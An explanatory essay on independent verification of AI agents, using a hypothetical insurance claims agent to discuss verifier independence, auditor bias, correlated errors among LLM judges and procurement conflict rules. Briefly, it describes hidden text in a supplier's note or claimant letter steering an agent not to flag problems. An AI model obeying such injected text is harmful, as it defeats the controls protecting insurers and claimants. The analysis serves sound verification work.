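# Independent verification of AI systems against a design standard, and the separation of adviser, builder, operator and verifier

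## Who designs, builds, operates and verifies an AI system

In independent verification, a party that neither built a system nor runs it checks the system against written requirements and reports what it finds. The practice is older than modern AI. For its Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one laboratory write software and another check it, according to *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press), part of a review of NASA's Space Shuttle software. In 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws providing for outside verifiers or auditors of AI, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

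Take an insurer that wants an AI agent to pay claims. An agent here is software, usually with a language model at its core, that reads documents, makes decisions and acts through other programs, such as the insurer's payment system. The insurer hires an adviser to specify what must hold the agent in check. A software firm builds the agent, the insurer operates it, and a fourth firm verifies it. The adviser's specification has four controls, a control being any technical or organisational measure that limits what an AI system can do or catches it when it errs:

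1. A person approves every payment above $5,000.
2. The agent cannot change a payee's bank details.
3. The system logs every action the agent takes.
4. Staff can stop the agent within ten seconds.

Insurers already run similar systems. In Australia, several AI agents share the work on Allianz's food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars, according to the company's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. One looks for signs of fraud, another calculates the payout, and an "audit agent" summarises the others' decisions. A person then decides on the payment. In Germany, Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

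### What each party makes, knows and stands to gain

The **adviser** writes the design standard, the requirements that the builder works to and the verifier checks against. Here it is a project specification; elsewhere it may be a public standard or a law. The adviser knows the reason for each control, which the programmer may not. For example, the $5,000 threshold might be based on the insurer's history of fraud losses. The adviser's reputation improves if the verifier declares the agent sound. If the agent fails a test, the software firm usually takes the blame, which limits the harm to the adviser. It is worse for the adviser if all four controls work and money still goes missing.

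The **builder**, here the software firm, produces the agent, the working controls and the documents that describe them. It knows which model the agent runs on, what its engineers tried and abandoned, and where their testing was limited. Kalkar and colleagues call this upstream information, in which they include training data, design methods, version records and pre-release error rates. If the agent passes verification quickly, the firm can hand it over, collect its fee and show the result to the next insurer. If the agent fails, the firm has to rework it, perhaps at its own expense.

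Once the agent is running, the **operator**, here the insurer, holds or could hold the most important facts. Its decisions on claims produce logs, complaints and incidents. Only the insurer is in a position to notice that its staff approve $6,000 payments in four seconds without opening the file. Kalkar and colleagues point out that such downstream information often goes uncollected. The insurer wants the savings that start when the agent goes live, but it also loses money if the agent pays the wrong people.

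The **verifier** begins with the least knowledge. It produces a finding on each requirement, with the evidence, and records every failure to meet one as a non-conformity. By the end, it should know how the controls behave when somebody is trying to defeat them, which the others may not know. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover one version of a system in one setting, and to list what the verifier left out. A pass for food-spoilage claims would then not apply to life insurance. They also treat findings as evidence for others to act on, so the decision to launch stays with the insurer and whoever regulates it. Ideally, the verifier gains nothing from either a pass or a fail. In practice, a pass pleases the client, but one that proves wrong can damage the verifier's reputation. This is one reason it matters which other roles the verifier holds.

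Two more parties stand outside the project. A **standard-setter** writes requirements for many systems, which the adviser may copy from or have to obey. An **overseer** licenses, inspects or removes verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues would have neither of them check systems, on the principle that no one should apply rules they set or police their own work in applying them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

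Most oversight bodies for AI are still only planned. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether organisations that test, inspect or certify are competent and impartial. Certificates of skill in checking AI systems existed by September 2025, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

The names for these roles vary. EU law calls the builder a provider and the operator a deployer. US bills usually call the builder a developer, and the US laws and bills often call a private verifier an independent verification organization (IVO).

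### Verification, validation, evaluation, audit and certification

People who write about AI often use these words interchangeably. Bogen (2025) says in *Assessing AI* that this habit causes mismatched expectations about what a check will deliver. The words lead to different questions when applied to the claims agent.

| Term | A question about the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the agent hold every payment above $5,000 until a person approves it? |
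| Validation | Do people with valid claims get the right money when they need it? |
| Evaluation | How often does the agent pay a claim that an experienced handler would refuse? |
| Audit | Do last quarter's records show that staff followed the approval rule? |
| Certification | Will an outside body sign a statement that the agent meets the specification? |

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. In the Shuttle review from National Academies Press, verification shows that software corresponds to what someone specified, and validation shows that the system meets its operational goals. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, keeps this distinction in the current edition of its standard. A system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose an agent that handles insurance claims must hold any claim above $5,000 for approval. A hailstorm produces thousands of roof claims,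 nearly all of them above that amount. The agent correctly holds them, the queue grows to three weeks, and families wait with tarpaulins over their damaged roofs. The agent would pass verification because it met its requirements, but fail validation because it didn't serve its users.

Other fields define verification and validation differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks against requirements, defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" and validation as "confirmation of plausibility" for an intended use. Its notes link verification to claims about past events and validation to claims about future use. Under these definitions, a firm verifies the claim that the system logged every action in October and validates the claim that staff will be able to stop the agent in ten seconds during next year's storm season. A California government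 glossary, CWDS's *Independent verification & validation (IV&V)*, nearly reverses the engineers' meanings. It defines verification as confirming that the requirements are correctly defined, and validation as confirming that the system implements them. Readers of a report that calls a system "verified" should therefore check how the report uses the word.

Evaluation is the loosest of the five terms. It can mean a measurement with no pass mark, as in the table, or a judgment against a standard. Brundage and colleagues use it in the second sense. They define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of what developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems claim about safety and security, plus evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards.

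ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information and judging objectively how far a set of requirements, fixed beforehand, is met. An audit can cover a product, a process or a management system, so an auditor may examine only how the insurer's staff behave. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower sense from accounting, in which an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes after launch, while "assurance" also covers how people built the system and continues throughout its life. The "audit agent" in the Australian claims system summarises each claim for the person who decides on payment. That makes it a control, not an audit or assurance, and a verifier would have to check it too.

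SIST (2020), the Slovenian institute's edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, defines certification as a third party's attestation, or statement, that something has fulfilled its requirements. A declaration is the equivalent statement by the builder about its own product. Accreditation is an attestation by a third party, such as UKAS, that the certifiers themselves are competent.

### Conformance and adequacy

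Suppose the verifier passes the claims agent on all four controls, and a fraud ring then files forty claims of $4,900 each. The agent pays out $196,000 without human approval because every payment is below the approval threshold. No bank details change, the log is complete, and the stop button would have halted the agent in ten seconds, but nobody pressed it.

The verifier made no mistake. It checked **conformance**, which is whether the built system matches the design standard. The design standard failed on **adequacy**, which is whether meeting it makes the system safe enough. Conversely, a stop button that takes twelve seconds is a non-conformity, but it may never harm anyone.

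*Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, includes both questions in its list for AI audits: whether a system's controls and performance are as claimed, and whether the system has reduced its risks sufficiently. Bogen likewise lists determining conformity and investigating the adequacy of safeguards as separate goals. Adequacy overlaps with validation, since an insurer needs its claims system to be safe as well as useful. But a validator looks at the system in use, whereas somebody could have judged the adequacy of the adviser's four lines before the software firm wrote any code.

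In the example, the adviser chose the controls and in effect vouched for them. A verifier that spots the $4,900 problem can mention it but can't mark it as a failure, because it breaches no requirement in the standard. Kalkar and colleagues want to keep verifiers within such limits. They would let lawmakers decide which risks call for regulation, partly to calm fears that verifiers would impose their own politics. That division seems reasonable as long as someone examines whether the controls are adequate. If nobody does, the insurer's board will probably be told that the agent is safe when it has only been shown to conform to the standard.

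### First, second and third parties

A check also takes its name from who makes it. ISO/IEC's vocabulary has three classes:

- A **first-party** assessment comes from whoever provides the thing under assessment, or from the thing's own designers, owners or investors.
- A **second-party** assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer.
- A **third-party** assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

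If the software firm tests its own agent, that is a first-party check, even if the firm hires an outside consultant to run the tests under its control. If the insurer tries out the agent before accepting it, that is a second-party check. The fourth firm in the example is a third party.

The adviser and the insurer are harder to classify. The adviser is a first party because designers count as first parties and the adviser designed the controls, even though the adviser belongs to no software firm and may feel like an outsider. The insurer is a second party while it is buying the agent and arguably becomes a first party once it owns the agent and uses it to serve policyholders. ISO/IEC gives regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as an example of second parties, because they represent users.

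Kim and colleagues define a third party more broadly than ISO/IEC does, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The insurer's internal audit department could qualify under their definition but would not under ISO/IEC's.

NTIA found that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones in 2024 and drew on better access to the relevant material, although people may judge their own work less strictly than outsiders would. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and described third-party firms as a relatively small portion of it.

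### Two meanings of "independent"

Calling the fourth firm independent could mean that it has no stake in the result, because the software firm does not own it, cannot dismiss it and cannot reward it for a pass. It could also mean that the firm worked out for itself what might go wrong and tested for that with its own tools, rather than relying on the builder's assumptions. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, which covers only the first meaning.

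The Shuttle review from National Academies Press names technical independence as well as managerial and financial independence. Managerial and financial independence means that an organisation outside the development programme chooses what to test and controls the budget for testing. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own analysis tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they should test it too, in case it causes both teams to miss the same error.

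A verifier can have organizational independence without technical independence, or the reverse. Suppose the fourth firm has no ties to anyone and a fixed fee, but reads test claims with the same language model that runs the agent. If a sentence buried in a claimant's letter tricks the agent, it may well trick the verifier's software too. Now suppose the insurer's internal auditors verify the agent instead, using a different model and some hand-written checks. They could catch the trick, but they might have to report it to the executive who promised the board an AI agent by spring and so has a reason to play it down.

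Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give figures for a similar pair of cases. Their system is a procurement agent, similar to the claims agent, that matches invoices against orders and deliveries and flags mismatches. In the fault they consider, text hidden in a supplier's note stops the agent from raising a flag. An outside firm whose software uses the same model family as the agent finds and reports the fault 8.9% of the time, while an internal team with unrelated tools does so 51.6% of the time.

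These figures come from a model whose inputs are assumptions, not measurements from real audits. It assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%. It also assumes that reviewers using the same kind of model as the agent catch about a tenth of what the agent missed, while reviewers using unrelated tools catch about 86%. The gap between the two results therefore mostly reflects the assumption that shared technology does more damage than a shared employer. If management suppressed nine in ten of the internal team's findings, that team's result would be 8.6%, about the same as the outside firm's.

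## How combined roles weaken a check

A verifier can leave a fault out of its report because it has an incentive not to report it, or because it never noticed the fault. Many faults go unnoticed through shared error, a mistake that designer and checker both make because they share assumptions, training, tools or data. A party that holds two roles may have either problem or both. For instance, an adviser that verifies a system built to its own specification has a reputation to protect, and it checks the system with the same assumptions it made when writing the specification.

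### Five threats to independence

Accountants were checking other people's work for a fee long before anyone checked AI systems, and their ethics codes list the ways this goes wrong. IESBA, the board that sets the profession's ethics standards, publishes the main international code in its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the accountants' international federation, IFAC, lists five threats, each of which could affect whoever verifies the insurer's claims agent.

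- A **self-interest** threat is the danger that money or some other interest will sway the checker's judgement. The verifier might hope to win a larger contract from the software firm next year.
- A **self-review** threat is the danger that a checker "will not appropriately evaluate" earlier work by itself or a colleague, in the wording of aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a set of course notes. If the adviser verifies the agent, it may not notice that its own fourth control is vague. The ten seconds could run from the moment staff see a problem or from the moment they press the button.
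- An **advocacy** threat arises when a checker promotes a client's position so strongly that it loses its objectivity. If the verifier has helped the insurer persuade a regulator that the agent is ready, a failed test would contradict its own argument.
- A **familiarity** threat comes from a long or close relationship. After six years of testing the same firm's products, the verifier's staff may accept a screenshot of the stop button working instead of pressing it.
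- An **intimidation** threat comes from pressure, real or perceived. The software firm's lawyers might threaten to sue over a draft finding.

One relationship can create several threats, as Dhillon notes in a textbook chapter on the Australian version of the code. If the software firm verifies its own agent, it is reviewing its own work while waiting for its fee. If its sales team has already promised the agent to other insurers, it is also an advocate. IFAC's guide tells accountants to judge whether a threat is acceptable by asking what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude, not just whether they feel objective themselves.

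### When honest reporting pays

The effect of a financial stake is easiest to see for a verifier that cares only about money. Let V be the value of keeping a client who wants a pass, L the verifier's loss if somebody exposes a false pass, and q the chance of exposure. Honest reporting pays when

q × L > V, or equivalently q > V / L.

If a client's business is worth $2 million to a verifier and exposure of a false pass would cost it $10 million, the chance of exposure must be above 20% for a false pass to lose money on average. At 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, which is less than the $2 million of business the false pass saves.

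If the verifier also sells the client $4 million of advice, V rises to $6 million, and the chance of exposure has to exceed 60% to deter a false pass. Once V exceeds $10 million, even certain exposure is not enough. A second role can also make exposure less likely. When the insurer verifies its own agent, it holds the logs and complaints that could reveal a false pass, and it would have to answer for that pass. The chance of exposure also depends on which control has failed. Missing approvals will show up in the payment records, but a broken stop button could go unnoticed for years if nobody needs to use it.

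The condition assumes that the client will certainly leave after a fail. If the chance of that is only 50%, the stake halves, and so does the required chance of exposure. More seriously, the condition assumes that the auditor knows the truth and is deciding whether to tell it, which is probably not the case for many biased auditors.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The facts were the same, but auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

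There was no real client, and nobody gained from either answer. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and had just signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. But the eight-point gap is modest, and because each group had its own loyalty, it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

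In a second experiment, Moore and his co-authors put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file on a company for sale. As a benchmark, eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the professors' figure, so they had a reason to set aside their client's point of view. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

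Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations, but the side they worked for had a large effect. With 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, it suggests that a flat fee does not fully prevent bias, because a verifier can come to see things as its client does without being offered a bonus.

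The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, but their valuations averaged $3.6 million above the professors' figure. In a third experiment, where every agent received a flat fee, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were right.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, a verifier's integrity protects against lying but not against this bias. The threat of exposure also cannot deter a verifier who sincerely believes that the system passed.

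Disclosing the conflict may not help. In a 2002 article that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that investors cannot work out how much to discount an auditor's opinion after learning of a conflict, and that disclosure may make the auditor more biased. They are also sceptical of stricter standards, because even a little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement. "Staff can stop the agent" leaves more room for interpretation than the insurer's $5,000 threshold, because it doesn't specify which staff, with what training, or at what hours.

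### How shared error defeats an honest verifier

An honest verifier with no stake at all can still pass a faulty system if it misses the same faults as the builder. Let p₁ be the share of faults that the builder's tests miss, p₂ the share that the verifier misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, when both parties miss equally often, 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. Then

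P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of AI models. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. If each party misses 10% of faults, the joint miss rate is 1% at r = 0. At r = 0.5 it is 1% plus half of 9%, or 5.5%. At r = 1 it is 10%, so the verifier catches none of the faults the other party missed.

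In a system with 1,000 faults, the builder would miss 100. A verifier that catches nine faults in ten overall would find 90 of those if its misses were unrelated to the builder's, but only 45 if they were correlated at r = 0.5. An insurer choosing a verifier by its overall record could not tell these cases apart. Correlation also distorts estimates of undiscovered faults that rely on the overlap between two teams' findings. Teams that think alike find the same faults, which makes the estimates too low.

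### Programs that fail together

Two teams can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each result. The largest gains depend on the programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail this way.

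Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

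Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from the two universities had faults in common. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. They offer one possible explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

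Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that the programs were small, that students had written them without a disciplined process, and that 200 acceptance tests per program were too few. They pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which were identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether its programs failed together, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Failures were not independent in that experiment either, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken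 part in it. Knight and Leveson seem to have won the argument about independence, but nobody had yet shown whether professional teams with stricter methods would share fewer mistakes.

The extra programs did help. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. Based on the individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on only about one if failures had been independent. A second check therefore helps, but it may help far less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Testing cannot establish how much less for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need.

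### Language models as checkers

Language models have made this old problem pressing again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that they have made code so cheap to write that people have started producing many versions of one program. Developers also use language models as "judges" to grade the work of other models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more when they were wrong. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so a better model is not necessarily a more independent checker. When one model graded another, it tended to mark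 a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

Adding more judges can help little when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote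 of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions of Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Picking a verifier model from a different family than the builder's may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on false statements from its internal activity. Pairing models across families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of these shared misses, and the rest depends on how often each model errs. The rate of shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair makes more sense than relying on the two models having different makers.

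Models also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three places.

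The models were not shown who had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly weakened the preference. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Ansari and colleagues also cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that the preference persists when judges answer only yes-or-no questions, the usual form of a verifier's checklist. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether the outside judges ranked them more accurately.

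The preference extends to related models. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues' *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges supported answers from another model in their own family 6.7 percentage points more than outside judges did. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Text from related models was about twice as predictable to the judges, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. Self-preference therefore behaves more like shared error than a conflict of interest, and paying the verifier differently would not remove it.

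Some of the apparent favouritism may be confusion about hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge had preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to see whether the judge would choose it just as readily. After this correction, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference were still statistically significant. Both favouritism and confusion can lead to a false pass, but using another company's model as the verifier might remove only the favouritism, because that model could be confused by the same questions.

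A builder that lets an agent review its own work as it goes should also expect a weaker check than a fresh session would give. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code and rate its correctness. When a model rated code in a fresh session, it gave working code a higher rating than faulty code in 99% of comparisons. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated the code in the same response in which it had written it.

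Suppose a manager replies "looks fine, thanks" to an email about something else, and the claims agent takes this as approval for a $7,000 payment. The verifier gives the correspondence to the same model and asks whether a person approved every payment above $5,000. The model may well misread the email in the same way and report no problem. A short script that matches large payments to signed approval records would show that this approval was missing. The builder's model could still help a verifier sort thousands of log entries for a person to read, but if it passes the system, that adds little evidence beyond the builder's own tests.

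### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Effect on incentives | Effect on shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the builder pays the verifier | Weakens the motive to please the builder | None |
| The verifier sells the client no advice | Leaves less business to lose and no advice to defend | Some, since the verifier did not make the adviser's assumptions |
| A false pass carries a heavier penalty | Deters lying, but not unnoticed bias | Little, unless it prompts better methods |
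| New staff take over the checks every few years | Reduces familiarity | Some, if they work differently |
| A model from another company does the checking | None | Small on average, but varies by pair |
| A script or a person repeats a check that a model made | None | Large, if the new method fails in different places |

Suppose the builder of the claims agent missed 100 faults. A publicly funded verifier reports every fault it finds, but it relies on the builder's tools and, at a correlation of 0.5, finds only 45. A second verifier uses unrelated tools and finds 90, but it withholds half of them for fear of losing the client, so it also reports 45. Changing who pays the first verifier would not help, but giving it unrelated tools would raise its total to 90. The second would also report 90 if it had no client to lose, while even perfect tools would raise its total only to 50.

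## Separating the adviser from the builder and operator

A verifier can't fail the claims agent for lacking a control that the adviser never specified. A conflict of interest at the specification stage is therefore harder to catch than one that arises later.

Suppose the insurer's adviser also sells software that records approvals. It may specify unnecessary features because its own product has them, or describe the approval record so narrowly that no rival's product complies. If the adviser has agreed to build the whole agent for a fixed $400,000, it has a reason to specify too little. Protecting payees' bank details might cost $60,000, so leaving that protection out of the specification adds $60,000 to the adviser's profit, and the agent still passes verification. If somebody else had written the specification and included the protection, a builder could save the same money by skipping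 it, but the verifier would record a non-conformity.

An adviser that also runs the claims department may be tempted to recommend a higher threshold for staff approval because it would reduce the department's work. If 2,000 claims a month exceed $5,000 and each takes ten minutes to approve, a $5,000 threshold requires 333 hours of staff time a month. If only 200 claims exceed $20,000, raising the threshold to $20,000 cuts this to 33 hours.

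### Conflict-of-interest rules in US procurement

The US Air Force faced this problem in the 1950s. In 1954 it hired an engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the companies developing its ballistic missiles, on condition that the firm made no missile hardware. In 1958 the firm merged with Thompson Products, a manufacturer that had financed it. Competitors objected to showing their designs to a rival, and a congressional committee pressed for a non-profit replacement. In 1960 the Air Force helped to set up the Aerospace Corporation, which gives engineering advice and makes no hardware.

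The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most purchases by US federal agencies, calls this problem an organizational conflict of interest. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* names three kinds from case law. A firm creates "biased ground rules" when it shapes a competition it may enter. It has "impaired objectivity" when it must judge its own work or products, and "unequal access to information" when it sees things through government work that its competitors cannot see.

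The strictest rule covers firms that provide systems engineering and technical direction, which includes setting specifications and directing other contractors. If such a firm lacks overall responsibility for developing or producing the system, it may not supply the system or any major component, or work as a subcontractor or consultant to a supplier. The Department of Energy's *Part 9* (2026), which contains the current text, explains that the firm should not be able to make "decisions favoring its own products or capabilities". The ban covers only the system in question. In an example from the FAR, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's power plant may not supply the plant's turbines but may supply the submarine's navigation equipment.

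Under a second rule, a firm that writes complete specifications for a product that needs no further development may not supply that product for a reasonable period, at least as long as the initial production contract. A firm that helps write the work statement for a competitive purchase also may not supply the system or service, unless it is the only source, took part in the development and design work, or was one of several contractors preparing the statement.

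The rule on evaluation is less strict and lets a firm assess its own offers, or a competitor's, if there are "proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". An agency head can also waive any of these rules in writing after deciding that applying it would not serve the government's interest.

If the insurer copied these rules, its adviser could not supply the claims agent or the approval software, but could still sell the insurer a payroll system.

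### Where the FAR overhaul left the rules

The conflict-of-interest rules have been in FAR subpart 9.5, within the part on contractor qualifications, for decades. Congress ordered an update in 2022. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* traces that law to public outcry over McKinsey, a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. In 2022, a House oversight committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid makers.

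In January 2025, regulators proposed moving the rules to a new subpart, 3.12 (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal would also have defined the three kinds of conflict, according to Fox Rothschild. Later that year, the government began rewriting the whole FAR. The rewritten Part 3 does not adopt the January proposal and leaves the subject to later policy, according to a notice from GSA, an agency that handles much federal purchasing.

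The overhaul text of April 2026 therefore keeps the rules in subpart 9.5, with few changes beyond wording, such as "must" for "shall". The ban on systems engineers acting as suppliers reads the same as in the codified *9.505-1 Providing systems engineering and technical direction*. Almost all agencies already use the overhaul texts as authorised departures from the old FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Regulators published a formal proposal covering Part 9 on September 18, 2026. Comments are due by October 19, and there is no date for a final rule.

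### Four ways to check a building

Building owners have tried several ways of separating design from construction. Suppose the design of an apartment block calls for fire dampers, flaps that close ventilation ducts in a fire. The crew installing the ducts leaves out six dampers and covers the gaps with a ceiling.

In the traditional arrangement, **design-bid-build**, an architect finishes the drawings, contractors bid on them, and the architect then visits the site to compare the winner's work with the drawings. The contractor could hide the missing dampers by closing the ceiling before the next visit. If the architect came in time, it would probably notice, because it knows where each damper belongs and saves nothing by leaving one out. But the American Institute of Architects' standard general conditions, A201 (2017), do not require the architect to inspect exhaustively or continuously.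 The architect might also keep quiet if its own drawings had omitted the dampers. The contractor is then more likely to notice, because it has to price and fit the parts.

Under **design-build**, the owner describes what it needs, and one firm designs and builds the building. The designers therefore work for the firm that left out the dampers. That firm could redraw the plans to match what it built, and the paperwork would no longer show the omission. A public building inspector or an expert working for the owner might notice, but only if they had seen the earlier drawings or knew that the ducts need dampers.

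This weakness matters most for work that is hidden once it is finished. In January 2016, a storm brought down about nine tonnes of masonry from a wall that had stood for about ten years at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. The city closed 17 schools that a private partnership had designed and built. Cole (2017), in the *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Construction of Edinburgh Schools*, found that bricklayers had not properly embedded the metal ties that hold the outer wall to the inner one. The builders' quality checks had missed this, and the council had relied on the partnership instead of arranging enough inspection of its own.

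An **owner's engineer** restores some of the outside scrutiny. The owner still uses a design-build firm, but hires a separate engineering company to write the requirements, review the firm's drawings and watch its tests. Power-station owners often do this. The engineer should notice if six dampers are missing from a revised drawing. The builder could still hide a departure that isn't shown on any drawing, and the engineer could stay silent about a gap in its own requirements.

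An **independent commissioning agent** operates the building's systems to see whether they work as designed. It would set off the fire alarm and check that each damper on the original drawings closes. The builder could hardly conceal six missing dampers from a full test, but might conceal them if the agent tested only a sample. The agent would probably not notice badly fixed wall ties, because they have no visible effect until the wind blows.

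*Building Commissioning* (Mills, 2009) collected results from 643 US buildings in which commissioning had uncovered more than 10,000 energy-related problems. The owners had chosen to pay for the work, so their buildings may not be typical. Version 4 of LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, lets a member of the project's design or construction team do the basic commissioning only in buildings under 20,000 square feet.

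### Why the adviser can make a good checker

The architect and the owner's engineer both check work against requirements they wrote. This can be an advantage if they have no stake in the construction, because they know what each requirement is for.

The claims agent's fourth control is that staff can stop it within ten seconds. The adviser wrote this to keep money from leaving the insurer. The software firm supplies a button that halts the agent in four seconds, but payments already queued keep going out for another minute. A tester who knows only the written requirement might time the agent and pass it, while the adviser would check the queue because they know the control is meant to stop payments.

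The same knowledge helps the adviser judge substitutions. If the software firm replaces approval by a named manager with approval by anyone who has a password, the adviser can tell whether the change defeats the control. Outsiders could also tell if the adviser wrote down the reason for each control, but specifications often omit these reasons.

US procurement rules already combine these jobs. The Department of Energy text defines systems engineering to include determining specifications, developing test requirements and evaluating test data, and one firm may do all three if it does not supply the system. The Aerospace Corporation still works this way. It helps the US military set requirements for rockets and satellites, then independently assesses whether they are ready to launch. This argument applies only to checking conformance, because an adviser that judged whether its own design was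 adequate would be reviewing its own work.

### The case for letting one firm do both

A designer who never builds anything may specify something that cannot work. For example, the adviser might require staff to be able to recall any payment within ten seconds, even though the insurer's bank sends payments in batches that nobody can recall. A builder involved in the design would point this out in the first week.

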